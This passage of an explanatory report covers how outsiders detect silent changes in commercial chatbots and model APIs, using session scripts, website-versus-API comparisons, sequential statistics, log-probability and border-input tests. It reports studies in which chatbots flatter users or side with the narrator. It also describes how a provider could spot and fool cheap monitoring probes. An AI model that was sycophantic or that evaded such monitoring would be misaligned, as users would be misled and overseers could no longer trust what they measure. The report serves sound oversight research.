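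Expired sessions are easier to handle. The script finds a login page instead of a chat box and can alert a person. Wang and colleagues' program retried failed logins up to five times with growing delays. An expired session is harder to notice when the chatbot also answers visitors who have not logged in, because the chat box still works, the arithmetic question still gets its answer, and only the members' features disappear. The script should therefore check for the account's name on the page first.

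Providers also limit how many messages one account can send, and many try to block automated browsers. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that pace, one session takes about 29 hours to run the study's 1,458 prompts once. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours of active running time in June and July 2026. They left out Mistral's chatbot because its free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Grok because its bot detection made automation unreliable.

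An image-editing check with its two controls uses three messages a day, so the quotas are rarely an obstacle. Bot detection is a more serious obstacle because it can end a record at any time, however few messages the monitor sends. It also means outsiders will tend to have the best records for the products that are easiest to automate, which may not be the ones that change most. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may also forbid automation.

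Products sometimes change during a study. Meta AI and Perplexity both offered long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it while Jarin and colleagues were conducting their audit, so the researchers had to exclude both products. Someone monitoring the products would have wanted to record when the feature was removed.

Memory causes the least visible problem. If a chatbot remembers earlier probes, its later answers may change for the test account alone. A monitor that asks about voting rules every Monday might start getting shorter answers because the product has recorded that this user already knows the basics. Jarin and colleagues found that deleting the old conversations is an unreliable remedy.

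Researchers invented two people, each with about 83 personal details rare enough that a chatbot was unlikely to guess them, and worked the details into ordinary conversations. They then deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail directly. ChatGPT still answered correctly 26.7 percent of the time, Microsoft's Copilot 23.8 percent, Replika 13.4 percent, Claude 0.6 percent and Gemini never. When the original conversations had included phrases like "remember this", Gemini's rate rose to 7.9 percent and Claude's to 5.0 percent.

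Switching memory off before the first probe is safer than cleaning up afterwards. Wang and colleagues did so, and researchers at Princeton used ChatGPT's temporary chats for the same purpose. A monitor can also occasionally run the probe from a new account. If the old account's answers have drifted and the new one's have not, memory is a likely cause, though the two accounts could also be in different groups of an A/B test.

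A monitor that runs with memory off will miss changes to the memory feature, which many products turn on by default. Memory needs its own check, on a separate account with memory on. Each week, the script could mention a new invented fact on Monday and ask for it in a new conversation on Tuesday.

### Whether the API can stand in for the product

Most researchers avoid logging in because it is so much trouble. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 96 percent of those studies, researchers tested models mainly through APIs.

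Feature checks have to use the website. Jarin and colleagues, for example, automated the websites because the APIs did not include long-term memory. Encarnación and colleagues found that the content of answers differed between ChatGPT's website and its API, and Wang and colleagues measured such differences across three providers.

The researchers compared seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They took questions from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and three covered social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy. They sent each question to the website and to the API in five separate trials between 6 March and 24 May 2026. To keep updates from distorting the comparison, the program waited until every session had a new conversation open and the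 prompt ready, then submitted all the prompts within seconds of one another. The researchers switched off web search and other tools. Where they could not switch off Gemini's search, they told it not to search.

The API's accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The API scored higher for all seven systems, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and the API scored higher in 40 of those.

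Some individual gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning in which the model fills a blank with one of two options, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 percent through the API and 75 percent on the website. For comparison, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark when the researchers tested both through the API with reasoning off. Someone who began monitoring through the API and later moved to the website without starting a new baseline could easily mistake the move for a change of model.

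The websites were also less consistent than the API. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 94.8 percent for the websites and 96.9 percent for the API. Repeated runs therefore disagreed 5.2 percent of the time on the websites and 3.1 percent through the API. Because random variation is larger on the websites, a monitor needs more repeats there to detect a change of the same size.

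The ranking of the systems did not carry over well either. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks, ranging from 0.07 for school mathematics to 0.96 for expert knowledge. This is partly because the systems' scores were nearly tied on the easier benchmarks, where a one-point difference can move a system several places.

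Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. They added system prompts that had circulated publicly, on the theory that the websites' hidden instructions caused the gap. Consistency fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, close to the websites' level. But the average size of the accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, barely moved, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (A simple average of the results they list for each combination gives 3.8 before and 4.2 after, which supports the same conclusion.)

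Some scores changed much more than the average suggests. On the sycophancy benchmark, where a higher score means less sycophancy, the added prompt took GPT-5.4 Thinking from 84.8 to 73.4, near the website's 75.6. Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell from 85.8 to 55.9, well below the website's 66.8. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 88.3 to 63.0, although its website had scored 91.3. System prompts can change results substantially, so hidden instructions remain a plausible cause of the gap, but an outsider can't reproduce them with a leaked and possibly outdated copy.

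Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in one case out of eight. But those trials covered only two benchmarks, neither of which was among those with the largest gaps.

The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the website and the API were running the same checkpoint, or saved version of the model's weights. The researchers matched them by name and documentation. If OpenAI served one version of GPT-5.4 on the website and another through the API, some of the gap reflects different weights rather than the interface. This matters a great deal for explaining the gap but less for monitoring, because the API would be a poor substitute for the website in either case. The study also tested only one subscription plan per provider, and its short exam questions are unlike most conversations.

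Klem and Peters provide a partial check with a different measure. They collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, mostly to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Pooling four kinds of sycophancy, they found more of it on the website than through the API for three products: 82 percent against 64 for ChatGPT, 64 against 45 for Claude and 57 against 47 for Gemini. DeepSeek showed less on its website, mainly because of one measure, how often a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, whichever side of the quarrel that is. DeepSeek's API did this in 82 percent of cases and its website in 43 percent.

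On that measure, the two studies got different results for ChatGPT. Both tested GPT-5.3 with posts from the same collection. Klem and Peters found the website 24 points more sycophantic than the API, while Wang and colleagues found it 3 points less sycophantic, which was not a significant difference. The samples were different, and the wording, plans and dates may have been too. Whatever the reason, researchers cannot safely use a correction factor from one study to convert API results into website results in another.

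Evidence on refusals and warnings is weaker. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the websites and the APIs in October 2025. The websites blocked posts from their automated browser, citing protection against traffic floods, so they entered the prompts by hand. They conclude that the websites consistently moderate more. GPT-4o compared each pair of answers and rated the website's as more moderated in 18 percent of cases for both products, and the API's as more moderated in 9 percent for Gemini and 13 percent for ChatGPT.

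The measured difference in moderation depends heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku rated ChatGPT's website answer as the more moderated in 78 percent of pairs. The two human annotators' figures for ChatGPT were 3 percent for the website and 1 percent for the API, and for Gemini they were 6 percent and 4 percent. With 100 statements, that is a difference of two statements for each product. A separate classifier rated Gemini's API answers as moderated more often than its website answers, the opposite of the headline result. Each statement went through each route only once, so random variation could explain some of the differences. Answer length is firmer evidence that the two routes differ. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website, and Gemini's were about a third longer through the API.

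*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study that used temporary chats, compared the ChatGPT website with the API in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or mania, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The API tests used the two endpoints that OpenAI describes as reflecting the models in ChatGPT. Even so, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, so the large GPT-4o gap is more trustworthy than the small GPT-5 one.

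All of these comparisons measure the gap between the product and the API at one time. Monitoring through the API could still work despite a constant gap, as long as changes to the product also showed up in the API. Less evidence is available on whether they do, and it is discouraging.

Scarso and colleagues tested Grok's website and API in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked how credible it was that migration threatens the genetic interests of ethnic groups, an idea that mainstream biology rejects. In the first round, Grok 4's website gave the claim credibility scores from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, the website gave scores of 70 to 75 every time, while the API's average stayed at 24.8. Elon Musk had retweeted a post about an update to Grok's system prompts on 7 November, just before the second round, but the researchers found no official documentation. These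 early rounds used fewer runs than the later ones, but a shift that large is unlikely to be chance.

The later rounds show why testing the API against the website once is not enough. In late November 2025 the two routes agreed closely on a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, averaging 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the website. By mid-February the API still gave 75, but 13 of 15 runs on the website returned only a zero.

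The API can change unexpectedly too. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's chat endpoint with another project's mid-August results on the same prompts. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's endpoint gave about the same results on both dates, so a difference in the test set-up is an unlikely explanation.

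A monitor with enough resources should run the same text probe through both the website and the API and keep a separate baseline for each. Comparing the two can help locate a change. If both sets of results shift on the same day, the most likely causes are changes to the model's weights or the serving software. If only the website results shift, a change to the system prompt, filters or routing is more likely.

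## How a monitor decides that something has changed

A single failed check rarely proves that a product has changed, because slow pages and dropped connections can also cause failures. A monitor therefore needs a rule for how many failures, or how large a difference in the answers, should raise an alarm. Requiring more failures or a larger difference reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

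### Runs of failures

Suppose a feature check fails by chance 5 percent of the time and a script runs it every hour. The script will record about 438 failures a year (5 percent of 8,760 checks) even if the company changes nothing. Waiting for several failures in a row reduces these false alarms. If failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next no more likely, three given checks in a row will all fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. With hourly checks, this happens about once a year. A run of five failures has a probability of about 1 in 3.2 million and happens about once in 400 years.

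If the feature has disappeared altogether, waiting for five failures in a row instead of three delays detection by only two hours. The delay is much longer if the feature has merely become unreliable. When the failure rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, the first run of three failures takes six and a half days to appear on average, and the first run of five takes more than five months.

The 400-year figure is also far too optimistic because outages make failures come in clusters. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classified 156 severe incidents in systems that run language models, notes that such incidents can disrupt thousands of requests. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) examined more than 6,000 Microsoft cloud outages from 2020 to 2022 and found about 1.8 with persistent effects for every one with intermittent effects. If the 438 failed hours a year came as six-hour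 outages, there would be 73 outages, and each would trigger both the three-failure and the five-failure rule.

A monitor can avoid mistaking outages for product changes by waiting longer than outages usually last, which it can work out from its own records. If an alarm required a feature to still be failing after 24 hours, none of the 73 outages would trigger it. The control actions described earlier also help, because a general outage makes the arithmetic question fail too, which voids the result. They can't detect an outage that affects only the image-editing service, so the wait is still necessary.

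### Many products and no end date

Watching more products produces more false alarms. A monitor that runs a hundred independent checks under the three-failure rule will get about two false alarms a week. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. This reduces false alarms, but each test then requires stronger evidence and so misses more small changes.

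Repeating one test also raises the chance of a false alarm. A daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate is more likely than not to raise one within two weeks. The Bonferroni correction is awkward here because it divides the significance threshold by the total number of tests, which is unknown for a monitor with no planned end date.

Sequential methods solve this by carrying evidence over from one check to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

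τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b}

The monitor computes a statistic W from all the results so far and raises an alarm at the first time t when W exceeds a threshold b. This alarm time is written τ. The best-known method of this kind is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

To watch for a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 20 percent, a CUSUM monitor adds 8 points to a running score for every failure and subtracts 1 for every pass, never letting the score fall below zero. A failure is 4 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, and a pass is 0.84 times as likely. The points are based on the logarithms of 4 and 0.84, which are in a ratio of roughly 8 to −1. While the feature works normally, the many passes keep the score low. Once a fifth of the checks fail, the score climbs by 0.8 points an hour on average.

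| Rule, with hourly checks | Average time between false alarms | Delay if the feature disappears | Average delay if failures rise to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures in a row | About a year | 3 hours | 6.5 days |
| Five failures in a row | About 400 years | 5 hours | 163 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 53 points | At least a year | 7 hours | About 3 days at most |

CUSUM is slower than either run rule to detect that a feature has vanished, but much faster to detect that one has become unreliable. The figures in the table assume that failures are independent, which they are not during an outage, so a seven-hour outage would set off CUSUM as well.

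*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a different sequential method, called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the product has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. In the feature-check example, the bettor's money is multiplied by 4 after a failure and by 0.84 after a pass. If the failure rate is still 5 percent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, or about 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. A large profit is therefore evidence that the product has changed.

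By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the bettor's wealth W *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that sounds the alarm when W reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often it checks.

CUSUM uses the logarithms of the same multipliers, but tops up the bettor's money to 1 whenever it falls below 1. As a result, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, but it reacts as quickly after a year of stability as after a day. Without top-ups, a bettor who keeps making the same bet loses almost everything in a stable month, and after a real change to 20 percent would need about 20 days just to win back the losses.

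Richter and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the bet adapt. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers how the scores of the original and current models differ, and sets the next bet. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

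where b is the original model's score, b′ is the current model's, and ε is a tolerance. With ε at zero, any difference in the scores counts. A larger ε lets the model change a little without setting off the alarm.

To test the method, the researchers removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, using up to 2,000 answers. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. The test detected all five versions in every repeat, even with ε set high enough to ignore a change in the sampling settings alone.

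The method suits a company comparing two of its own versions better than an outsider, because every new prompt must also be run on the original model, which the outsider may no longer be able to access. Collecting a large set of the original model's answers in advance would avoid this problem.

### Answers that vary on their own

Text is harder to compare than passes and fails, because a model can give different answers to the same question when nobody has changed anything. Most of the variation is deliberate. For each possible next token i, the model computes a score called a logit, z_i, and the software picks a token at random with probability

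P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At high temperatures the choice of token is more random, and as T approaches zero the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

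The variation may also be periodic. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term drift in the scores, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20 percent of the variance. Together, these cycles moved the average score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

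Wang and colleagues found that the hour of collection explained almost none of the variation. The two results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The 20 percent is a share of the variation in averages of ten answers, where much of the random variation has cancelled out. For single answers, the share would be roughly 2 percent. Tschisgale and Wulff also found no peak at 24 hours, and they attribute the peaks at 21 and 31 hours to a daily pattern that differs between weekdays and weekends. They tested one problem on one model, which isn't enough to settle the question, but the precaution is easy to take. A baseline should cover at least a full week, and a monitor should compare Monday mornings with other Monday mornings.

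### Comparing two sets of answers

Because single answers vary, a monitor needs to compare a set of old answers with a set of new ones. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The monitor tests whether P = Q, where P is the distribution that produced the old answers and Q is the one that produced the new answers.

A permutation test measures how likely a difference between old and new answers is to arise by chance, without assuming anything about the shape of either distribution. Suppose five old answers have 98, 100, 101, 104 and 107 words, and five new ones have 90, 92, 94, 95 and 99. The averages are 102 and 94, a difference of 8. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the ten answers into two groups of five was equally likely. Of the 252 possible divisions, 4 give a difference of 8 or more in either direction. The p-value, which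 is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, is therefore 4/252, or 1.6 percent. With larger samples, a computer tries a random selection of the possible divisions.

The test works only if the "old" and "new" labels would be arbitrary had the product not changed. If all the old answers came from quiet nights and all the new ones from busy afternoons, a low p-value could reflect the time of day.

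A monitor can compare more than length. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method that measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The method adds the average similarity among the old answers to the average among the new ones, then subtracts twice the average between old and new. The result is an estimate of a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. It is close to zero if the two sets come from the same distribution, and it grows when answers resemble their own set more than the other.

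Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models with 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens, and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent when they stored the weights at lower precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Its power was much lower for the mildest reduction in precision. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that a monitor can notice a change without guessing its subject.

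Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor likewise compares distances within and between sets, after converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It gets p-values from permutation tests and combines them over time with a method related to the betting method. Each new set is compared with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would skew every later comparison in the same direction. The p-values therefore aren't fully independent evidence.

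A simpler approach measures properties of the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They recorded features of each text, such as its word count, share of long words, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They compared two models one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60 percent of the old texts and 45 percent of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points.

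Word count, long words and tone separated the models well, but some other features, including the use of common verbs and a standard readability score, did not always do so. Testing many features raises the false-alarm problem again, and Dima and colleagues tried two remedies, the Bonferroni correction and Fisher's method. Fisher's method merges several p-values into one but assumes that the features are independent. The team chose word count, tone and vocabulary for it, although measures of vocabulary tend to depend on text length.

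The test needs a lot of text to detect small changes. In one experiment, each sample contained 22,000 texts from a mixture of two models, and the test compared how predictable the texts were to GPT-2, an older model. It could distinguish mixtures that differed by four percentage points, but not by one. The test's advantage is that its results are easy to understand. A monitor can report that answers have become shorter or more cheerful, while most of the more sensitive methods show only that something has changed.

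### Log probabilities

Repeatedly generating long answers is expensive. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues in France, needs only one token of output because it uses the log probabilities that some APIs return along with the text. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a possible next token. These APIs typically return the values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a monitor can compare how likely the leading candidates were instead of recording only which one was chosen.

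The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. It repeats the request several times, because the log probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests. For each token i, it averages the log probabilities in the old sample, giving ā_i(old), and in the new one, giving ā_i(new). The test statistic is the average absolute difference between them:

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |ā_i(old) − ā_i(new)|

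Here n is the number of different tokens in the returned lists. If three tokens shifted by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.10, S would be 0.06. When a token is missing from one response, the monitor fills in the lowest value in that response, since the missing value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

A prompt of one innocuous letter is enough to detect a change because most alterations to a model, such as fine-tuning or lower precision, affect weights throughout it. In laboratory tests, longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

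Chauvin and colleagues used a much less sensitive rule to monitor live services. They compared each 24-hour window of results with the one before and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. These thresholds protect against false alarms across 189 endpoints, but an S of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The live rule would probably miss many of the tiny changes that the laboratory test can detect. It would also miss slow drift because it has no fixed baseline.

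The larger limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers, returned them on request.

### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and a partly different team get similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. Their method relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

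A tie between two tokens is useful because a low temperature magnifies any difference between their logits. At temperature T, the odds between them are exp((z₁ − z₂)/T). Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a small change to the model raises one logit by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the odds move from even to about 51 to 49, a shift that takes thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, they move to about 148 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now produces the same one nearly every time.

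For most prompts, though, one token is clearly the most likely, and a low temperature makes small changes harder to detect. If that token's logit leads by 2, the model outputs it every time, both before and after a shift of 0.05.

The paper's central theorem generalizes this contrast. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, which determines how well the best possible test can detect a very small change to the model:

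SNR² = (1/T²) × hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

In this formula h is the direction of the change in the model's weights, J describes how the logits respond to changes in the weights, and Σ describes how much the output token varies from one request to the next. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. As T approaches zero:

- if k = 1, SNR² → 0
- if k ≥ 2, SNR² → ∞, for almost every direction h

Lowering the temperature makes 1/T² grow without limit. If one token has the highest logit, the output stops varying and Σ shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so changes become undetectable. If several tokens tie for the highest logit, Σ settles at a fixed size and 1/T² dominates, so changes become highly detectable unless they move all the tied logits by the same amount and leave the tie intact. Chauvin and colleagues call this jump in detectability a phase transition, by analogy with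 water freezing.

Computers round logits, which creates exact ties that in theory should almost never occur. Small fluctuations on servers can also make the output vary when logits are nearly tied. To find border inputs, the monitor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. A perfectly tied prompt passes this screening 75 percent of the time. Three tries use fewer requests per border input found than two do, and a fourth would reduce that number further only if more than three-quarters of all prompts were border inputs.

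The monitor then samples each border input, say 50 times, to record which tokens appear. Later it takes a few new samples. The simplest test reports a change if any token appears in one set but not in the other. With k equally likely tokens, n₁ old samples and n₂ new ones, its false-alarm probability is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tied tokens, 50 old samples and three new ones, the first term is practically zero and the second is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. A quarter of the time, all three new samples will be the same token, and the monitor would then conclude that the other token had disappeared.

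Missed changes are much rarer, at least for the kind of change the method targets. If the tie breaks and only one token remains, the test misses the change only if all 50 old samples were that same token, which has a probability of at most (1/2)^50.

A better test on the same few samples would not solve the problem. Another theorem in the paper shows that with three samples on each side, any test's false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to at least 1/16. Taking ten new samples instead of three would cut the simple test's false-alarm rate to about 0.2 percent, but would cost more than three times as much.

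Chauvin and colleagues chose five prompts with three new samples each. More prompts help only if the monitor combines the results sensibly. If it raised an alarm whenever any one of the five prompts seemed to have lost a token, the false-alarm rate would rise from 25 percent for a single prompt to 76 percent. The researchers therefore measured how far the token frequencies had moved on each prompt and averaged the five distances.

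When two tokens are evenly tied, three identical new tokens give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. All five prompts would reach 0.5 by chance only about once in a thousand checks. The distance also handles lopsided ties better. If one token had appeared in 90 percent of the old samples, three identical new tokens would be unremarkable, and the distance would usually be only 0.1.

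The live monitoring added a persistence rule. The team took new samples once a day and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If the daily results were independent, the probability of four consecutive readings that high by chance would be about one in a trillion. As with outages, the real risk is higher, because a misconfigured server can affect several days in a row. The rule also delays every detection by four days and ignores changes that the provider reverses sooner.

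### Tests on models altered on purpose

Nobody outside a company knows every change it makes to a live service, so live monitoring can't show how many changes a method misses. To measure this, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces altered copies of an open model, from barely changed to ruined. The copies are altered by ordinary fine-tuning, a lighter form called LoRA, pruning (setting some weights to zero), or adding random noise to the weights.

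Each method was scored by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher change score to a comparison of the original model with an altered one than to a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The log probability paper of December 2025 used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and 58 altered copies of each. It compared log probability tracking with model equality testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark.

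| Method, December 2025 tests | AUC (95 percent confidence interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The paper's token counts imply that the costs cover one request per prompt each hour, so collecting a new sample of ten takes ten hours.

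The first two confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the algebra questions were nearly as accurate overall as log probabilities. The methods differ much more clearly in price and in sensitivity to small changes. Log probabilities reliably detected pruning when about one weight in a thousand was removed. The algebra questions detected it reliably only at about one weight in 16, and model equality testing only at half the weights. LoRA was hard to detect with all three methods because it changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does. In one of the models, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a single LoRA step.

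Model equality testing did much better in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, which mostly involved larger changes. It may therefore still be useful for detecting when one model has been replaced by another, despite its poor result here.

The border-input paper of February 2026 used nine models, a wider range of alterations and different settings, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, again at GPT-4.1 prices, with five prompts and three samples each. The researchers also tried many settings for the competing methods, including temperature zero, to give them a better chance. The best competitor that used only output text was model equality testing at temperature zero, which scored 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 for $67 a year, about 30 times as much. Where log probabilities were available, they still did slightly better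 than border inputs. Border inputs scored 0.87 on the hardest fine-tuning test, which was one training step on one example.

These results are strong evidence that cheap tests can detect small changes to a model's weights. They are weaker evidence about commercial products, because the models were small, the researchers simulated the server traffic, and TinyChange includes only changes to weights, with no edited system prompts, new filters or routing changes.

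### What the tests leave out

Some changes affect only a fraction of requests. A provider might send one request in ten to a cheaper model, and most of the new sample would look normal. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case for open models, which an outsider can run locally. Its method measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. The adjustment is necessary because honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts.

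An adapted version of model equality testing, calibrated to tolerate such choices, never detected a 10 percent substitution with 200 requests. *API-TAIL* detected one at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while its false-alarm rate stayed below 7 percent on all 26 honest endpoints. In one of the other three settings, it never detected that a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with typical user settings.

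Tests of the first token can miss changes that appear later in an answer. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might leave the first token unchanged. These tests can also miss changes in how a model chooses between tools, which *AgentProv* (2026) tests directly by comparing how often a model selects each tool in fixed situations. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger brings out. Their method also tracks one scored behaviour at a time, so it needs a reliable way to score that behaviour, which is difficult for something like deception.

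A provider could also treat the monitor differently from other customers. In an earlier workshop paper, Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that a regulator should pose as an ordinary customer so that a dishonest company can't substitute a compliant model during the inspection. The cheapest probes are easy to recognize because few customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token. A provider could store its old response to that request and keep returning it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that doing so would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the company's reputation more than the hidden update would. That may deter large companies, but a monitor that suspects deliberate evasion should mix in longer, more natural prompts.

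A statistically clear difference may also not matter to users. A move to new chips can shift log probabilities without making any answer noticeably better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues still count such a move as a change because it can affect the reproducibility of research. Richter and colleagues' tolerance is one way to ignore small shifts, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

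The most sensitive methods work only through the API, because ordinary chatbot websites don't return log probabilities or let users set the temperature to zero. The word-distribution test needs only finished text, so it could run on a website, but at Wang and colleagues' pace one account would need 18 days to collect 22,000 texts. None of these tests would detect a missing upload button, a memory feature that had stopped saving facts, or a correction queue that had stopped.

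## What continuous monitoring of commercial model APIs has found

Chauvin's group has run both of its cheap tests on commercial APIs. The log probability test ran hourly for more than four months in 2025, and the border-input test ran daily for 23 days around January 2026. Together, the tests flagged 45 changes, and a provider's public changelog confirms one of them.

### Before the cheap tests

Earlier researchers mostly relied on benchmarks. In 2022, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested. Their 2023 paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had released these as separate versions, so the change was not silent, but many users took the results as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

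The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that every number in the test was prime. They tested composite numbers and found that the March version labeled nearly every number prime, while the June version labeled nearly every number composite. The model's usual answer had changed, but neither version could tell primes from composites. Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their own test and still found a fall, from 84 percent to 51 percent, with the lower figure about what guessing would give.

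The objection is stronger against their programming test, which counted code as a success only if it ran without editing. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and these alone were enough to make it fail. A change in behaviour therefore does not necessarily mean a loss of capability, especially in tests based on a single token.

DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips started in 2025, gave five models a set of benchmark questions four times a day. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, it ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is $365 per model per year, compared with 14 cents for hourly log probability checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

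In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, comparing their answers with those of the weights Meta had released rather than with the endpoints' own earlier answers. They found statistical differences at 11 endpoints. This kind of test can catch a host that has served an altered model since the first day, whereas a monitor that checks only for changes would record that endpoint as stable.

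### Hourly checks of 189 endpoints

The log probability deployment covered 189 endpoints at 10 providers between June and December 2025. It monitored each endpoint for a little under three months on average, for a total of 42.8 years across all endpoints.

Their alarm rule reports only very large jumps from one 24-hour average to the next. This strictness is reasonable at this scale, because hourly checks over 42.8 endpoint-years make about 375,000 comparisons, and a rule that misfired once in 10,000 would produce about 37 false alarms. But averaging over 24 hours hides short faults, since a six-hour fault shifts the average by only a quarter of its size.

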